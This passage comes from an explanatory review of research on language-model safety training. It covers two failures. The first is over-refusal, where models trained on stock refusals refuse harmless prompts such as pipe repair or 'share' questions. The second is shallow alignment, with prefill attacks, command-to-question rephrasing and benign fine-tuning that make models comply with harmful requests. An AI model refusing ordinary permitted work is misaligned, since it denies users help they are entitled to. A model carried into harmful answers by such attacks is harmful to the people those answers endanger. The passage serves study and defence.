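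The pattern even appeared without training. Kim and Kim put five example exchanges into the prompt of the base Llama model, three of them with responses to harmful requests. The model answered 81% of XSTest's harmless prompts when those three responses gave only rationales, and 52% when they gave stock refusals followed by rationales.

A full training process can evidently avoid the problem in other ways. Meta's own safety-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 85% of XSTest's harmless prompts, more than any of Kim and Kim's versions, and complied with only 7% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and 4% of those in MaliciousInstruct. Meta hasn't disclosed the training data, so outsiders can't tell which part of it was responsible. Kim and Kim's results show the effect of stock refusals when little else in the training set counteracts them.

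### Refusal wording or a fixed opening?

Kim and Kim also tried to separate the effect of a stock refusal's wording from the effect of its sameness.

They first moved the refusal to different positions in the rationale. Llama answered 39% of XSTest's harmless prompts when the refusal came first, 58% when it was in the middle, and 60% when it came at the end. The same sentence therefore lowered the answer rate much less when the model could write about the request before refusing. Some of the remaining gap to 71% may come from the judge, which would count a response that ended with a refusal as a refusal even if it had answered the prompt completely.

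They then replaced the single refusal with 15 handwritten ones, from formal to empathetic, which kept the refusal but made it less uniform. In another version they put "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale, which restored a fixed opening unrelated to refusing. The table gives compliance on XSTest's harmless prompts.

| Model | Stock refusal, then rationale | "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 15 varied refusals, then rationale | Rationale only |
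|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 44% | 55% | 71% |
| Mistral-7B | 49% | 55% | 63% | 75% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44% | 51% | 44% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 54% | 43% | 65% |

Training with the friendly prefix cut Llama's compliance by 27 points compared with rationale-only training, nearly as much as the 32-point drop from stock refusals. The phrase is harmless, but in the training set it preceded every warning and none of the ordinary answers, so once the model opened a reply with it, a warning was likely to follow. When asked how to fix a cracked pipe, the Llama model trained with the prefix thanked the user, called pipe work potentially dangerous and recommended a plumber, while the rationale-only model explained how to use epoxy putty.

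Much of the harm from a stock refusal therefore seems to come from its regularity, regardless of what it says, though the share varies by model. The prefix accounted for 20 of 26 points in Mistral and 17 of 24 in Gemma, but only 11 of 28 in Qwen, where the refusal wording seems to matter more.

Varying the refusals recovered about half of the lost compliance in Llama and Mistral, little in Qwen and none in Gemma. Mistral also became less safe, with compliance on AdvBench rising from 1% to 10%, so some of its gain may reflect a weaker tendency to refuse anything. The refusals were still quite repetitive, with only 15 spread over 256 examples. Each appeared about 17 times, and training went through the set ten times.

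*Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) draws its training refusals at random from 20 templates, such as "I must decline that request", to avoid overfitting to one pattern. Kim and Kim's results suggest that such variation helps some models, but less than removing the stock sentence does.

### Tying the opening to a chosen word

A fixed opening makes a shortcut easy, but it doesn't determine which cue the model will use. To look for the cues, Kim and Kim blanked out one token of the prompt at a time and measured the change in the model's uncertainty about its first token. Their measure of uncertainty was the entropy

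H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of each possible first token v. If H is close to zero, the model is nearly certain how to begin. On AdvBench, H averaged 0.04 for the Llama model trained on stock refusals with rationales and 1.11 for the rationale-only model.

Kim and Kim then inspected the influential tokens by hand for 79 XSTest prompts. In the model trained on stock refusals, they judged that the influence came from a risky word in 48 prompts, meaningless material in 24 and meaningful content in 7. In the rationale-only model, they judged that it came from meaningful content in 78.

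This is suggestive at best. Any fixed opening makes the first token easy to predict, so the low entropy is weak evidence about judgment. The sorting also shares a weakness with Shi and colleagues' measurements, since a risky word can be essential to a question's meaning.

In a better experiment, Kim and Kim chose the cues themselves: the words drug, kill, money, steal and shoot. They gave all 256 harmful prompts rationale-only replies, then made one version of the training set for each word by adding a stock refusal to the roughly 51 replies whose prompts contained it. If the model ties refusal to the word, training on the "shoot" version should make it refuse more harmless questions about shooting photos or goals, but no more of the other questions.

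The table shows Llama's compliance on 50 look-alike prompts for each word. The last column gives average compliance across the four versions in which the stock refusal was paired with a different word.

| Word in the prompt | No stock refusals | Stock refusals with this word | Stock refusals with another word |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 70% | 83% |
| kill | 82% | 76% | 82.5% |
| money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
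| steal | 64% | 52% | 65.5% |
| shoot | 88% | 72% | 88.5% |

The prediction holds well for four of the words but not for "money". Compliance on the money prompts fell by at least 18 points in every version, even when no refusals had been added to the replies to those prompts. It fell by 24 points when they had, so only 6 points, or three of the 50 answers, are specific to the word. Kim and Kim's statement that the other categories stayed comparable is therefore wrong for money. The spillover was wider in Gemma and Qwen, where adding stock refusals for one word often lowered compliance for several others.

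Even after allowing for this, refusal was still linked to the chosen word. For all four models and all five words, compliance was lowest, or tied for lowest, in the version that paired that word with the stock refusal, averaging about 11 points below the other four versions. All versions used the same harmful prompts and rationales, so the placement of the stock refusals must have caused the difference. A few dozen examples were enough to link a word to refusal, even in harmless questions.

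### The harmless parts of harmful prompts

Kim and Kim planted their cue, but *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports one that entered a real dataset by accident. VLGuard is a safety training set for models that take both images and text. Its only training prompts that begin with "share" are unsafe ones, and the reply to each is a refusal. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on VLGuard refused 4.5% of harmless questions. When the researchers reworded the questions to begin with "Share", it refused 92%. Before safety training, it refused 0.4% with either wording.

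A cue for refusal can be a word like "share", which no developer would find alarming or put on a list of sensitive terms. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, argue that such cues are everywhere in safety data because a harmful prompt usually has harmless parts. A request for help with a fake testimonial video, for example, also mentions making a video and endorsing a product, and training pairs all of it with a refusal. Xue and colleagues use the term "refusal trigger" for the harmless part that remains after removing the explicit harm from a harmful training prompt.

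GPT-4o produced a trigger from each harmful prompt, and each trigger was checked to confirm that GPT-4o would answer it. For a training prompt about how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents from an office, the trigger was a question about how to get documents from an office filing cabinet "legally and securely". GPT-4o then rewrote each trigger to be less and less like the original. The first rewrite was a paraphrase. The second could drop one element, in this case the word "legally". The third was much looser, in this case a question about how to "safely obtain documents from an office environment".

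The researchers tested these on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that other developers had modified to stop it refusing. Before the new safety training, the model refused about 4% of the triggers. After the training, which included harmless examples, it refused 71% of both the triggers and the paraphrases, 64% of the second rewrites and 45% of the third.

Paraphrasing hardly mattered, so the model hadn't simply memorised phrases. It had learned something closer to a topic, and refused prompts about filing cabinets and office documents whether or not they mentioned a burglary. Relying on a topic is still a shortcut, so "surface cue" can cover more than individual words.

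The decline from 71% to 45% is weaker evidence than it looks, because looser prompts may sound less suspicious. Before Xue and colleagues trained it, a Llama 2 model in the same study already refused 22% of the triggers but only 3% of the loosest rewrites. After training on refusals alone, the Llama 3 model refused at least 96% of every kind of prompt, but this adds little, since one might expect it of a model trained on nothing else.

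Xue and colleagues also report that the ordinary prompts a trained model refused produced activations closer to those of the triggers than the prompts it answered did. The comparison is nearly circular, though they take it as strong evidence for their account. They measured activations at the end of the prompt and in the later layers, which may already reflect the coming refusal. This model refused almost all the triggers, so any prompt it was about to refuse would resemble them in that respect, whatever the topic.

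### Adding harmless prompts that match

If the harmless remainder causes false refusals, a model should improve when it also sees that material with helpful answers. In their usual set-up, Xue and colleagues trained on harmful prompts with refusals and about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. They then replaced the Alpaca instructions with only 248 triggers and helpful answers to them. The results for the modified Llama 3 model were:

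| Test prompts | Before safety training | With Alpaca | With matched triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (Koala), refused | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| School maths (GSM8K), refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Database code (SQL-1k), refused | 1% | 99% | 5% |
| OR-Bench hard set, refused | 17% | nearly 100% | 59% |
| Harmful requests (SorryBench), answered | 86% | 1% | 8% |
| Harmful requests (HEx-PHI), answered | 85% | 0% | 2% |

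The matched examples made a large difference, though not quite as large as the paper claims. Xue and colleagues write that their method reduces refusals to below the original level. In these imitation experiments it did not do so for either model they tested, and refusals of general requests were still four times as common as before training. Their combined score is also unreliable, so the separate rates are a better guide. They define the score as an average but print a sum in one table, and the same untrained model scores 89.95 there and 70.72 in another.

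Alpaca refuses 96% of school maths problems, which raises a question about the theory, because it can't be reacting mainly to topics left over from harmful prompts. Xue and colleagues attribute the improvement on technical prompts to words such as "drop" and "execute", which are ambiguous in database code, but that doesn't explain why the model refuses arithmetic problems.

Another possible explanation is that Alpaca's instructions differ so much in style from the harmful prompts that the model could separate the two groups without considering harm. It might then have refused anything that didn't look like Alpaca. Matched examples share the topics and much of the phrasing of the harmful prompts, so harm is the main difference. If so, the 248 examples worked by removing an easy way to tell the groups apart, and the individual triggers mattered less.

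Closer matching reduced false refusals, but it could also make the model comply with more harmful requests. When Xue and colleagues built the harmless examples from the original triggers, the model refused 21% of general requests and complied with 8% of SorryBench's harmful requests. Those rates were 55% and 3.5% with the second set of rewrites, and 60% and 4.2% with the loosest. In a run that used rewards instead of imitation, matched examples again reduced false refusals, but the model answered 25% of SorryBench's requests, compared with 8% when the harmless examples came from Alpaca.

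The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". If a model deflected a harmful request without using such a phrase, they would have counted the response as an answer, so the loss of safety may be smaller than it appears. Some harmless requests counted as answered may also have been deflected.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026), by another research team, reports a similar benefit from a different kind of pair. Both prompts mention the same event or institution, but the harmless one asks for a factual explanation and the harmful one asks the model to advocate or persuade. Adding such pairs to the training data sharply reduced false refusals, while the refusal rate on harmful prompts stayed high.

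### Grammar as a cue

Matching the topics leaves other regularities in the data. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) examined the grammar of post-training data for three families of open models. Depending on the family and the stage of training, 59% to 87% of the prompts they classified ended in a command, and most of the rest ended in a question. If nearly all harmful examples are commands, a model may learn to refuse harmful commands but not the same requests phrased another way.

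Klerings and colleagues found this weakness in all 16 released models they tested, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model ten tries at every harmful request and counted the request as answered if any try produced harmful help. Compared with commands, the least protected grammatical form raised the share of answered requests by 15 to 71 percentage points.

Kim and Kim's models learned only by imitation and from small training sets, so fuller training might have removed surface cues of this kind. These finished models had fuller training, and the dependence on grammar remained.

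Klerings and colleagues tested whether the data were responsible by training a base Llama-3.1-8B model with two versions of the safety examples. When all the harmful training prompts were commands, the model answered none of the harmful commands in the test but 85% of the same requests in the least protected form. When the harmful training prompts came in a mixture of forms, that rate fell from 85% to 8%. The model's general abilities hardly changed.

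Compliance with harmful commands, however, rose from 0% to 23%. Klerings and colleagues suggest that this happened because the mixture contained fewer harmful commands to learn from and because the ordinary examples, which were still mostly commands, taught the model to obey them. They regard the experiment as evidence about the cause, not as a general remedy, because any dataset will have some bias and nobody can list in advance every cue a model might use.

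## How much of safety training sits in the first words of the reply?

Safety training can tie refusal to the wrong features of a request, and it can also leave most of a reply unchanged. Qi and colleagues described this second problem as shallow alignment in a June 2024 paper, although other groups had noticed similar patterns shortly before. They started from the observation that refusals tend to begin with the same few words. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful prompts, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". A safety-trained 7-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma opened 96.7% with "I am unable".

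To test how much such an opening alone reduces harmful replies, Qi and colleagues started every reply from the base versions of both models with a stock refusal. The base model wrote the rest, and GPT-4 judged whether the result was harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B base: harmful replies | Gemma 7B base: harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
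| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The researchers tried five phrases, and the least effective still cut Llama's rate to 16.4%. The differences between phrases make sense, since a writer may still help after "I apologize" but seldom does after "but I cannot". The base models could follow this pattern without assessing harm, so the same phrases would presumably also have stopped them answering harmless questions.

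A developer could therefore come close to a good safety score by changing a few tokens, so the shortcut is available. To find out whether real safety training uses it, Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their base models one token at a time.

### Measuring the change token by token

Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. At position t of a reply it is

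D(t) = Σᵥ P_safe(v) × ln [ P_safe(v) / P_base(v) ]

where the sum runs over every token v that could come next, and both models have read the same prompt and the same reply so far. D is zero if the two models agree exactly. It is large if the safety-trained model strongly favours tokens that the base model thought unlikely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that only two tokens are possible, one that refuses and one that answers. Safety training raises the probability of a refusing first token from 0.02 to 0.96:

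0.96 × ln(0.96/0.02) + 0.04 × ln(0.04/0.98) ≈ 3.6 nats

Further on, it raises the probability of a refusing token from 0.50 to 0.52:

0.52 × ln(0.52/0.50) + 0.48 × ln(0.48/0.50) ≈ 0.0008 nats

The change at the first token is more than 4,000 times as large. In a model with this profile, safety training affects almost nothing but the choice of the first token.

Qi and colleagues used a version of GPT-3.5 with its safeguards removed to generate harmful answers to the HEx-PHI prompts. They then measured D, the divergence between the safety-trained and base models' next-token predictions, along those answers. For both Llama and Gemma, D was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model predicted the next words much as the base model did.

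Safety training isn't the only difference between the two models, so the curve doesn't measure its effect alone. The chat versions had also learned to follow instructions and to sound like an assistant, which changes how a reply opens. Any two models also tend to agree more as a text goes on, because a half-written sentence has few sensible endings. Still, the divergence stayed low in the middle of harmful answers. It would have risen there if the chat versions had learned to break off such answers, because they would have given refusing words a high probability.

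### Why training stops at the opening

Imitation and reward training usually do little to correct this, since neither usually involves a harmful answer that is already under way. In an extreme case described by Qi and colleagues, training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also zero, even if the model would write every later token with certainty.

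The model learns little from the later words of a refusal, because a base model can already guess much of what follows "I cannot". In imitation training, each example pushes up the score of the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. A token with p = 0.02 gets a push of 0.98, and a token with p = 0.97 gets 0.03.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) turned this into a theorem in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. If the base model gives every token beyond some position a probability above 1 − ε, then the gradient of its predictions there, which determines how much training can change them, is smaller than C√(2ε), where C is a constant. The result also covers direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The later tokens of both replies contribute little to training, even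 though the rejected reply is a complete harmful answer, because the base model is also confident about how a harmful answer continues.

The theorem describes an idealised model. In two Llama base models, Lyu and colleagues found that token probabilities rose sharply after the opening but levelled off around 0.5. By the formula above, a token with p = 0.5 still gets half the maximum push. So the mechanism explains why a model learns more from the opening, but not why it would learn nothing from later tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a similar explanation, in which the training signal concentrates on early tokens and decays after them.

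When a safety-trained model refuses, it nearly always does so at the start of its reply. In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3 models that Meta had safety-trained on 800 prompts from six kinds of attack. The 8-billion-parameter model produced a refusal word in 480 replies, and in 478 of those the word came within the first five tokens. For the 70-billion-parameter model, it was 441 of 443.

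### When the usual opening is missing

Many attacks on safety-trained models work by getting the model to start its reply without the stock refusal. Qi and colleagues found that when a reply contained the beginning of a harmful answer, the share of harmful results rose from near zero to over half. These attacks show that refusal depends heavily on the opening, and that little in the rest of the reply makes up for its absence. A model that fails this way may still recognise that it is writing something dangerous, but carry on because nothing in its training taught it to stop partway through.

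Results in *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) fit this possibility. On each of four test sets, Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of the time when it had to continue long harmful answers, but at least 95% of the time when a prompt asked it to judge whether the answer so far was harmful. Although the question hints that something is wrong, it raised refusals on XSTest only from 14% to about 21%, so the model wasn't simply agreeing that anything it had written was harmful.

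*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, similarly finds that evidence from the wider literature is compatible with shallow alignment in selected models, but is not enough to show that safety as a whole is a filter attached to an otherwise unchanged model.

### The fixed markers before the reply

Software places fixed marker tokens, called the chat template, before and after a user's message, and the reply starts straight after the closing markers. Because a model processes text from left to right, of these markers only the closing ones can hold information about the message. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, suspected that whether a model refuses depends mainly on the information in these closing markers.

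One study paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same length and gave both to six safety-trained models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. On harmful requests, attention tended to move from the request to the markers that close the prompt. In one part of Llama 3 8B, for instance, it moved from a noun in the request to the marker that names the assistant as the next speaker.

Attention alone doesn't show what drives a decision, so the researchers also intervened. While a model processed a harmful request, they replaced part of its internal information, either at the request or at the closing markers, with the corresponding part from a harmless request. They then used a simple classifier to measure the model's tendency to comply from its activations. Replacing the information at the markers had a large effect even when they changed only a few attention heads, while replacing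 it at the request had much less effect in most of the models. When they continued the replacement at the markers during the reply, the models often complied with harmful requests whose wording had not changed.

Leong and colleagues call this reliance on the markers a shortcut, but their experiments mainly show where the decision is made, and a careful assessment could be stored at the markers as easily as a crude one. The closing markers are identical for every request, so they can't be a cue for harm in the way that "kill" or "share" can. Any information they hold about harm came from the request. That information is already at the markers by the time the model is ready to reply, so it is unsurprising that altering the request's own positions then changes little.

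The location of safety training within the reply still matters if it makes safety depend on a particular format. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) compares ways of restoring safety to models that have lost some of it in later fine-tuning. With one existing method, attacks on a Llama 2 model succeeded 3.1% of the time when the attacker and the defender used the same template and 46.3% of the time when the defender used a different one, though the requests were equally dangerous in both cases.

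Leong and colleagues also found that classifiers trained on the model's activations at the markers could recognise harmful content in the first 50 tokens of a reply. They used such a classifier to monitor replies and strengthened the model's internal signal of harm when the classifier detected harmful content. In Gemma 2 9B, this cut the success rates of three attacks from 62–94% to 0–12%.

### Training a model to stop partway

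A more direct remedy is to supply the examples that ordinary safety data lack. Qi and colleagues built 256 of these, which they call safety recovery examples. Each contains a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The model reads the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and learns to continue with the refusal. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further to minimise

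0.2 × E[ −log P(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ) ] + 0.8 × E[ −log P(y′ | x′) ]

where E stands for the average over the training examples. Half the time k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. In the right-hand term, x′ is an ordinary request and y′ is the model's own earlier reply to it, so this term discourages the model from changing its behaviour on harmless requests.

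The extra training cut the share of harmful replies from 42–57% to 3–5% when replies began with 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer. Two other kinds of attack also became less effective, though one still succeeded on 18% of the HEx-PHI prompts. The model's win rate on a general test of helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The KL divergence from the base model rose at the later tokens of harmful answers, which removes one doubt about the original measurement by showing that it can detect safety training deep in a reply.

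These tests stayed within the 100 tokens that the training had covered. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested a version of Gemma 2 9B, trained in the same way, on longer harmful openings. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, it refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the test set. They conclude that recovery training merely pushes the point of failure deeper. That seems a little harsh, given that the ordinary version refused at most 1.3% of the time at the same depth. If the Gemma training also stopped at 100 tokens, a good part of what the model learned carried over to replies five times as long. The training also didn't increase false refusals on XSTest, which went from 14% to 13%.

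Yuan and colleagues wanted a model that could refuse at any position. They argue that a decision made at the first token has to rest on the request alone, which sometimes contains too little information, because the harm becomes apparent only as the answer takes shape. Their method, decoupled refusal training or DeRTa, minimises

−log P(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ) − Σₜ log P("sorry" | x, h₁, …, hₜ₋₁)

The first part is a recovery example, with k anywhere from zero to the full length of the harmful answer. The sum trains the model to make "sorry" more likely as the next word at every position in the harmful answer. An answer of 300 tokens trains the model to stop at 300 points, while a recovery example does so at only one. The harmful tokens don't count toward the loss, so the model doesn't learn to write them.

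The researchers trained a Llama 3 70B base model on 3,000 harmful prompts and 60,000 ordinary examples. Six attacks succeeded 70.6% of the time on average after standard safety training and 8.8% of the time after DeRTa, while helpfulness barely changed. Most of the improvement came from the sum. On the four attacks that need no access to a model's internals, recovery examples alone reduced the average success rate from 63.6% to 55.8%, while the sum alone reduced it to 17.6%. The model also learned to refuse later in a response. When its training included the sum, 22.3% of its responses contained a refusal word after the thirtieth token, though it still almost always refused before giving any harmful steps.

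But false refusals on XSTest rose from 18.8% to 64%. DeRTa makes one stock word likely at every position in 3,000 harmful answers, so it probably strengthens the same habit that Kim and Kim produced by adding more stock refusals. Evidently, a model that can stop anywhere in a reply can still be poor at judging when to stop.

Adding 200 XSTest prompts to the training data cut false refusals to 18% but raised the average attack success rate to 13.2%. The true drop in false refusals may be smaller, because the researchers measured them on the rest of XSTest, whose harmless prompts come in only ten types. If all 200 added prompts were harmless, only 50 harmless prompts remained for the test.

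### Making the first decision explicit

Another approach keeps the decision whether to refuse at the start of the reply but makes it explicit. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) added two special tokens to a model's vocabulary, one for refusals and one for answers, and put the appropriate token at the start of every training reply. The trained model then begins each reply by predicting one of the two. The software emits the refusal token whenever its probability exceeds a threshold, so a developer can adjust the threshold to make the model more or less cautious without retraining it.

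Jain and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B with a dataset that covers several reasons for declining. Some requests are unsafe, while others are incomplete, can't be answered or ask the model for feelings it doesn't have. The dataset also includes contrast examples, which resemble these requests but deserve an answer. The special tokens reduced wrong refusals only when the training data included contrast examples. When the training data contained refusals alone, the model wrongly refused 31.8% of the contrast prompts in the test without the tokens and 32.9% with them. With contrast examples in training, the rate was 18.2% without the tokens and 13.3% with them. All four versions refused at least 99% of the unsafe requests.

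In another experiment, the only refusals in training were replies to questions about dates or recent events that the model couldn't answer. The model still began refusing about 15% of general trivia questions, which it had almost always answered before. Adding an equal number of contrast examples prevented this. Refusal can therefore spread to unrelated questions even when the refusals in training don't involve harmful requests or alarming words.

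Lowering the threshold makes the model refuse more requests of every kind. At T = 0.1, the model with a single refusal token wrongly refused 22.8% of the contrast prompts, up from 13.3%. With a separate token for each reason for declining, the researchers could raise refusals in two categories by about 5 and 8 percentage points while false refusals stayed near 12%. But changing a threshold doesn't change how the model ranks requests within a category. If a question about killing a Python process scores higher than a blandly worded request for something dangerous, no setting of T will get both right.

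The experiment also gives some evidence that the first token does not fully determine the rest of the reply, even in a model trained to signal there whether it will refuse or answer. Of 1,048 replies that opened with the refusal token, 29 went on to answer. Many of these gave a disclaimer about the model having no opinions and then helped, which is reasonable. Of the 323 replies that opened with the answer token, 46 were refusals.

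### Are newer models still shallow?

Most of the evidence so far comes from models released in 2023 and 2024. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues also tested later ones, including gpt-oss, the open model that OpenAI released in 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. On plainly harmful prompts, the open models refused almost every time, but after about a sentence of a harmful answer they refused less than 10% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but it was below 25% after roughly a paragraph. The researchers looked for phrases such as "I cannot" in the next 50 tokens, so they would have missed a model that abandoned the harmful answer without using one. That could matter more for newer models if their refusals are less formulaic.

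They then interrupted the reply at intervals to insert the template marker that normally opens the model's turn. After each marker, the model wrote up to 20 tokens, and the software stopped the reply if these contained a refusal. With no further training, this restored Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95%, even after 500 tokens of a harmful answer. The result supports both sides of the argument about shallow alignment. The model could evidently respond to the harm in what it had written, but it did so reliably only at the kind of position where its training had placed refusals.

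*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) reports that a wide range of recent open-weight models have stronger internal safeguards than earlier generations, but that their safety still depends on the opening words of their replies.

The shape of the KL curve also depends on the reply format a model learns. *ShallowDefend* trains a model to write an assessment before a token that states its decision, a design related to the reasoning models discussed later. The divergence between versions with and without safety training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision, and then faded. The model now decides after it has written something about the request, but what follows the decision is still much like what it would have written without safety training.

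Researchers outside Anthropic can no longer run the most direct test on the latest Claude models, which is to supply a bad opening for the reply and see whether the model recovers. Anthropic used to let developers write the start of Claude's reply, and its guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, presented this as an aid to formatting and role-play. Claude 4.6 and later models don't support the feature, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from Agno, a company that makes software for AI agents. Removing the feature closes one route to harmful replies, but it doesn't show whether the models would now recover from a bad opening.

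## Why is a memorised refusal easily lost in later training?

After a model's safety training, companies and researchers often fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples, to improve it at a task such as tutoring. Even when none of the examples is harmful, the model often becomes more willing to help with harmful requests.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They trained two safety-trained models on a single pass through the Alpaca data and had GPT-4 rate the replies to 330 harmful prompts. The share of replies with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Mixing refusals into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate only to 21.8% with 250 added safety examples and 22.1% with 1,000.

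Very little training data can be enough to weaken refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples raised its rate of harmful replies from 6.2% to 75.4%. But the training also damaged the model's general abilities. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 69% to 55%, and with 5,000 examples it fell to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is better evidence that refusals are especially fragile, because after 100 examples its rate of harmful replies rose from 7% to 64% while its MMLU score fell only from 74% to 70%.

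Gentler training does less damage. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged, the Llama model gave harmful replies only 2.4% of the time after 100 examples, but 45% after 5,000. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, attribute much of the loss to poorly chosen training settings. By making smaller and steadier updates, they cut unsafe replies from 16% to about 5% in a Llama 2 model trained on Dolly, another harmless dataset. Training on a third dataset, ORCA, caused almost no loss. They counted a reply as safe if it contained a known refusal phrase, so they were measuring whether the stock phrases survived.

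Some of this loss is ordinary forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that models forget more of their earlier abilities the further new training moves their outputs on the new task, measured by KL divergence. The paper didn't test refusals, and ordinary forgetting doesn't explain why Qwen lost so much more safety than knowledge.

### Refusals as outliers

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, suggest that the stock refusal itself is partly to blame. They call it an outlier mode, meaning a kind of reply that hardly varies with the request and that the original model would have been unlikely to write. They measure the second property by perplexity:

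PPL(y | x) = exp[ −(1/n) Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ]

where n is the number of tokens in the reply y and P comes from the original model. A perplexity of 4 means that the model gave the reply's tokens a probability of one in four on average (strictly, the geometric mean). On this account, a stock refusal is a special case added to the edge of what the model normally writes. Training can add it quickly, and later training can overwrite it just as quickly. A reply that explains what is wrong with a particular request would be closer to the model's ordinary writing and should last longer.

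The researchers tested how uniform refusals are by giving Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct 1,000 normal and 1,000 harmful instructions from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. The most common five-word opening appeared in about 1% of replies to normal instructions and over 20% of replies to harmful ones. Half of Llama's replies to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information".

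That uniformity is unsurprising because developers often reward it, and it doesn't show that the refusals are fragile. Zhang and colleagues' claim that the refusals are improbable refers to the model before safety training. Liu and colleagues found that safety replies had lower perplexity on average than general ones, but they measured this in models that had already learned the phrases. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because training can make an improbable sentence almost automatic.

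If a refusal is just a string to memorise, a model should learn any other fixed string in the same way. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training a model on harmful instructions mixed with ordinary ones. The reply to every harmful instruction was the same refusal in one version, the same fluent but unrelated sentence in another, and a natural response written for that instruction in a third. They measured how much the model's replies overlapped with the intended wording.

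The model learned the refusal and the unrelated sentence about equally fast. Within roughly 100 training steps it reproduced either one almost perfectly, including on harmful instructions it hadn't seen. So making sense as an answer gave the refusal little visible advantage. The overlap for natural responses stayed much lower, but overlap is a poor measure of how well the model learned them, because it compares each answer with only one of the many good ways to explain why a request is harmful. The test also measured only learning, so it doesn't show that the model would forget the two fixed sentences at the same rate.

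### What the gradients add

The researchers also measured the gradient that each kind of reply produces at the start of training. A gradient is a list of how much the loss would change if each adjustable number in the model changed slightly. Its norm is the square root of the sum of the squares of its entries, and a large norm means that the example pushes the model toward a large change. The cosine between two gradients is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated.

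These measurements come from Llama-3-8B on four harmful prompts and cover only the output head, the last part of the model, which turns its internal state into scores for the next token.

| Reply to learn | Loss | Gradient norm | Cosine with fixed refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.6 | 1.00 |
| Arbitrary fixed string | 7.09 | 54.4 | 0.30 |
| Fixed explanation | 4.30 | 26.2 | 0.23 |
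| Natural response | 1.23 | 7.3 | −0.05 |

The fixed refusal pushed the model eight times as hard as the natural response did, and about as hard as an arbitrary string. A fixed explanation, which gives the same reasons for every request, pushed harder than the natural response but less hard than the fixed refusal.

Zhang and colleagues don't treat these figures as isolating a cause, because the replies differ in several ways. Natural responses are longer, refer to the request, and were more probable to begin with. Each difference could lower the gradient norm. Improbable tokens produce larger gradients almost by definition, and a short refusal has few predictable later words to dilute its improbable opening. A fixed string also makes all four prompts push the model toward the same tokens, whereas the gradients from four different responses partly cancel out. And a large gradient at the start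 of training is only indirect evidence about what happens to the behaviour months later, when someone else trains the model on something different.

### Training on natural responses

A more useful test is to train models on different replies, train them again on harmless data and see what they retain. For this test, the researchers developed Naturalness-Enhanced Safety Targets (NEST), which changes the replies used in safety training but not the training method.

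In the imitation version, an instruction-tuned model writes the replies that a base model learns from. The researchers ask it to analyse how and why each instruction is harmful and to respond accordingly. Because instruction-tuned models tend to give stock refusals, the researchers first reduce this tendency. For Llama, this cut the share of replies with a conventional refusal opening from 94% to 0.2%. It also lengthened the average reply from 36 to 117 words, which gave the base model far more safety text to learn from.

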